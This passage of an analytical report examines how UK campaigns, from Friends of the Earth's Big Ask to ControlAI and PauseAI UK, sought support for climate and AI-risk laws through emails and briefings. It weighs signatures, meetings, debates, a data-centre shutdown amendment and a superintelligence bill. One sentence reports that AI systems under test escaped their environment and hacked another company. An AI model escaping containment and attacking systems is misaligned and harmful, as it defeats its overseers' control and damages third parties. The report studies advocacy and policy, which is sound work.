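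Other events also helped. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and the Stern report on the economics of climate change came out in 2006, the UK's emissions had stopped falling, and some energy companies were asking for clear targets. More than 100 organisations had joined a climate coalition, whose rally in London that November drew over 25,000 people. The breadth of this coalition is the first of at least four reasons given in an interview published by the Energy Institute for Parliament's strong support for the Act. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, treat the Act as part of a wider change in climate and energy policy between 2006 and 2010, too wide for a campaign for one bill to have caused alone.

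Childs helped to run the Big Ask, so he had a reason to see it as decisive. But he and Carter disclose his role, and they drew on about 20 interviews with people involved in climate policy as well as the campaign's own records. Miliband publicly thanked Friends of the Earth, and other academic studies agree that it played an important part. There is a strong case that the organisation made a difference, since it invented the proposal and ministers initially preferred other ideas. It is less clear that the postcards did, because Friends of the Earth had used the same constituency methods in earlier campaigns on home energy and road traffic, with much less success.

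### When the same pressure failed

Friends of the Earth didn't get everything it asked for. After the government promised a bill, the campaign pressed for legally binding annual targets. It had the same supporters and many of the same MPs on its side, and by July 2007 more than 170,000 people had backed it. Ministers refused, arguing that a cold winter could make the country miss an annual target through no fault of the government. The Act set five-year budgets instead. Bryony Worthington, who came up with the original idea at Friends of the Earth and then helped the government draft the bill, thought annual targets were a distraction.

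Two other demands succeeded. The Act raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions to 80%, and it covered aviation and shipping. More than 80 Labour MPs had called for both changes, but ministers agreed only after their new independent advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, recommended them. Postcards could show ministers that people cared about climate change, but were less useful in arguments about how to design a carbon budget.

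Support from a majority of MPs, or close to it, isn't enough without the government's support. The Local Electricity Bill had the public support of 322 MPs but didn't become law. The People's Vote campaign generated thousands of emails to MPs in one week of 2019 but never got its referendum. In both cases ministers opposed what the campaign wanted, and no rival party could make them change their minds.

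## What have UK campaigns on AI risk achieved with emails and meetings?

UK campaigns on AI risk have persuaded more than 100 politicians to sign public statements, helped bring about debates in both Houses of Parliament, and worked with MPs on proposals for new laws. They haven't yet changed the law. Meetings seem to have produced far more signatures than constituents' emails. But nearly all the figures come from the campaigns or their allies, and the effects of the two methods are hard to separate.

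### ControlAI's briefings and email tool

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In late 2024 it began asking UK politicians for meetings, without any contacts in Parliament to introduce it.

At these meetings, staff explain the risk and ask the politician to sign ControlAI's short *Campaign Statement*. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

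ControlAI's *Write to your MP* web page generates an email once a user enters their postcode. More than 3,000 people had used it by September 2025.

The fullest account is an assessment by lgonza and a co-writer, which covers the period up to 5 May 2026. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They got their figures on ControlAI from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that it should get more funding. They disclose these ties and invite criticism, but nobody independent seems to have checked the figures.

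| ControlAI in the UK, to 5 May 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Politicians who signed the statement | 125 |
| *of which* at Westminster | 93, almost equally split between MPs and peers |
| *of which* in devolved legislatures | 32 |
| Meetings | More than 160 |
| Previously uncommitted politicians who signed after a meeting | About 48.5% |
| Emails from UK subscribers | More than 10,000 |
| Signatories credited directly to those emails | About 5–10 |
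| Staff working on UK politicians | About 3 |

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Only 14 were with staff alone. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

MPs have signed ControlAI's statement, although the MPs and staff who first saw it predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The careful wording may have helped. Signatories only have to accept that experts have warned of extinction, not predict it themselves, and Labour MPs are asking for something their own party promised. Signing is a bigger commitment than joining a parliamentary group on AI, but a smaller one than backing a ban.

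By lgonza's calculation, ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year from December 2024, one of the fastest rates among nine UK campaigns. The rate is about 75 a year if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began. Only about 46 of the signatories were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign an early day motion in 18 months, although it had more staff and asked for less.

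### How many emails does a signature take?

If 10,000 emails led to between 5 and 10 signatures, each signature took between 1,000 and 2,000 emails. Roughly one meeting in two led to a signature. The rate per meeting is hundreds of times higher, but the two rates aren't comparable, mainly because the politicians who met ControlAI had agreed to do so. An MP with no interest in AI could decline a meeting and so not be counted as a failure. The emails went to each sender's own MP, interested or not, including ministers, who are unlikely to sign a statement that puts pressure on their own government.

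The emails were also spread thinly, averaging about 15 per MP over more than a year. An office that gets 2,000 emails a month receives that many in a few hours. The number may vary widely between constituencies, but ControlAI hasn't published a breakdown.

More than a third of the signatories were peers, who have no constituents to write to them. The 5 to 10 signatures from emails are 4–8% of the total, but if they all came from MPs, they are between a tenth and a fifth of the MPs' signatures.

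Meetings and emails also take up different people's time. In the table below, each email is assumed to take its sender one minute and the MP's office slightly longer.

| Time per signature | |
|---|---|
| Supporters sending 1,000–2,000 emails, at 1 minute each | 17–33 hours |
| MPs' offices handling them, at 1.2 minutes each | 20–40 hours |
| ControlAI's staff working on briefings | About 7 working days, or 50 hours |

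The last row divides three people's work over 16 months, or about 880 working days, by all 125 signatories. On these rough figures, a signature takes a similar number of hours by email or by briefing, so emails don't look hopeless. But the briefings take the time of a few paid specialists, while the emails take a minute from each of many volunteers and leave more than half the work to MPs' offices. The table leaves out the time politicians spent in meetings and the cost of building a mailing list with about 50,000 UK subscribers.

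A signature often can't be credited to one method. Recruitment was slow until 40 or 50 politicians had signed, according to García Martínez. After that, supporters introduced ControlAI to colleagues and meetings became easier to get. More constituents were also using the email tool, which García Martínez credits with making the subject more prominent for MPs. If an MP gets 15 emails, agrees to a meeting partly because of them and then signs, ControlAI will probably credit the meeting.

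Emails and meetings together don't account for all the signatures. ControlAI reports briefing more than 150 parliamentarians. If 48.5% of 150 signed afterwards, that accounts for about 73 of the 125 signatures, and emails account for up to 10 more, which leaves more than 40 politicians who must have signed in some other way. Some signed before their meeting started or without having one, perhaps because a colleague had already signed. The estimate that emails led to 5 to 10 signatures is also ControlAI's, and the assessment doesn't explain how signatures were credited to emails.

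ControlAI could test whether emails from constituents make MPs more likely to agree to a meeting. It would ask subscribers in a random half of constituencies to email their MPs, then request meetings with MPs in both halves.

Barry Gardiner, who doesn't answer template emails individually, is one of the signatories. Nobody has published what persuaded him, but an MP's policy on replies is a poor guide to whether they will support a campaign.

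### PauseAI UK's letters and visit to Parliament

PauseAI UK, which wants a global pause in developing the most advanced AI, relies more on volunteers. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties who called on the company to honour its safety commitments.

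PauseAI UK's members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, so emails probably contributed more to this letter than to ControlAI's statement. However, there is no count of the signatures these emails produced, and two of the most prominent signatories, Baroness Kidron and the former defence secretary Lord Browne, are peers, not MPs. Both also signed ControlAI's statement, so the two campaigns' totals overlap. The letter was fairly easy for Labour MPs to sign because it criticised a company rather than the government.

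A couple of months later, Google let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 3 Pro before its release. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was at least partly responsible. It may have been, but Google might have given the institute access anyway.

PauseAI's international website also offers a template through its *Email Builder*, where users pick a concern and an action, then edit a draft. PauseAI advises them to read up on the politician, explain why they care and mention recent local news. Users must replace the name placeholders by hand, and anyone who forgets will send an obvious template of the kind Tim Loughton complained about. In the standard draft, the user asks the politician to work towards treaty negotiations, which a backbench MP can call for but can't start.

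The UK group's 2026 campaign seeks something more practical, a law making AI companies liable when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyber-attack on national infrastructure or a biological threat. Supporters asked their MPs to sign an open letter to the prime minister, and PauseAI UK told them its email builder would let them request a meeting in 60 seconds. As evidence of the danger, the campaign cites a case from February 2026 in which one person used commercially available AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take the personal data of 195 million people.

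On 23 June, volunteers went to Parliament to make the request in person, with green cards as a backup. Some weeks beforehand, the event page showed that 12 people had signed up, though more may have joined later.

One volunteer from Oxford, who had never written to an MP and had found the idea daunting, used the email builder to ask for a meeting. The MP agreed and saw three constituents together. The volunteer had expected ten minutes, but they talked for 45. The MP was sympathetic but often had different concerns about AI. The MP didn't commit to signing the letter at the meeting, because they hadn't read it yet, but signed it later.

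In this case, the email led to a meeting, which seems to have persuaded the MP to sign. The example is encouraging, but someone whose MP had ignored the request would have had less reason to write about it, and PauseAI UK doesn't appear to have published how many volunteers met their MPs or how many of those MPs signed. If only the original 12 went, and three of them shared an MP, the visit could have reached ten MPs at most.

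PauseAI UK also proposed a debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. MPs can question a minister there but don't decide on legislation. The group sent all MPs a briefing beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Some of the MPs who spoke had signed the letter to Google DeepMind, so collecting signatures may have helped the group find speakers.

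### From signatures to a proposed law

The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who had signed ControlAI's statement, asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for its help, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He also quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control.

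The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. One peer compared this with IVF, where Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo experiments when scientists could not yet keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Constituents' emails can't have had much direct influence on either debate. ControlAI's briefings clearly helped, and the MI5 warning gave Lord Fairfax a reason to raise the subject without relying on a campaign group's word.

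In March, one of the statement's signatories, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it.

The amendment, NC12, would let the technology secretary order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow this only if an AI system in a data centre has caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and there is a reasonable likelihood of severe consequences, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The minister would have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the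 development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law anywhere.

Three months later, on 3 June, Parliament's website still showed that the House hadn't considered NC12. MPs completed the bill's remaining Commons stages on 16 June. Later that summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the Lords to take the amendment forward in the autumn. MPs voted 255 to 77 against another amendment to the bill, which would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

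Briefings and drafting help probably contributed most to NC12, along with the government's decision to introduce a bill it could be attached to. It isn't public whether Sobel first took up the subject because of a briefing, a constituent or his own reading, and there is no evidence that letters persuaded the co-sponsors. The statement did give ControlAI a list of sympathetic MPs to approach, and at least two of the co-sponsors, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed it.

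ControlAI has had much less contact with the ministers who would have to accept such an amendment. lgonza and the co-writer found records of 530 meetings on AI between ministers and industry or pro-AI voices from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that ControlAI chose to focus on backbenchers and peers, and that ministers have good reasons to meet companies. But the gap may help explain how the campaign could sign up 125 politicians without changing government policy.

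### The campaign on AI and copyright

The creative industries had far more advantages when they opposed the government over AI. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Musicians, writers, photographers and newspapers saw this as a threat to their income. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the government's consultation, newspapers across the country carried the same "Make It Fair" message on their front pages, and the campaign asked readers to write to their MPs.

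Many of the people it appealed to had a direct stake in the outcome. An illustrator can tell her MP which commissions she has lost and how many other people in the constituency do similar work. People who write about superintelligence may care just as much, but they are mostly describing something that hasn't happened yet, so it is harder for them to show an MP how the issue affects the constituency.

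Baroness Kidron led repeated attempts in the Lords to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require AI companies to be more open about the copyrighted work they used. The Commons rejected each attempt, and the bill became law in June 2025 without the requirement. But the government agreed to publish reports on copyright and on the economic effects of its options, and it later backed away from the opt-out as its preferred policy.

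The creative industries got ministers to reconsider but didn't get the protection they wanted. Isolating the effect of emails is no easier here than in the AI risk campaigns, because there seems to be no published total of emails sent, and politicians were also hearing from record companies, publishers and famous musicians, including Elton John. The newspapers that urged readers to write also covered the dispute as news, which gave the campaign publicity that ControlAI can't get from its mailing list. The campaign still couldn't get the new duty past the government's majority in the Commons.

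### Did the alarm of 2026 produce more letters?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. This gave campaigners a real incident to cite. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported at the end of July that more than 125 lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign. The total was almost the same in early May, so either recruitment had slowed or nobody had updated the figure.

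On 8 September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and create powers to monitor work that might lead to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would also create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, but that bills from backbenchers very rarely become law.

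Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names five of the signatories, four of whom are also on ControlAI's list of supporters for its earlier statement. Many of the letter's signatories therefore seem to have been existing ControlAI supporters. Fewer politicians signed the letter than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May, probably because supporting a ban is a bigger commitment and the campaign had less time to collect signatures.

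The government said the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on risks to national security. The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. Most backbenchers' bills run out of time on Fridays.

AI risk was widely covered in the news that month because Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. By 16 September Parliament had invited him to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). Many people probably wrote to their MPs about it, but nobody has published a count. Reports of extra mail that autumn are about constituents using AI to write emails on any subject, and ControlAI's published email total stops in May.

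mySociety could help to fill this gap by repeating its analysis of WriteToThem messages. AI risk wasn't among the leading campaign subjects from July to September 2025, so a large rise in the same months of 2026 would be easy to see. ControlAI and PauseAI UK could also publish monthly totals for their own tools.

Politicians were talking about the issue more. On 1 October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" at Westminster and called for a middle ground, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By 4 December Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports. ControlAI had spent two years telling politicians much the same thing, but the events of that summer and autumn could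 easily have led Burnham to this view without any emails from constituents.
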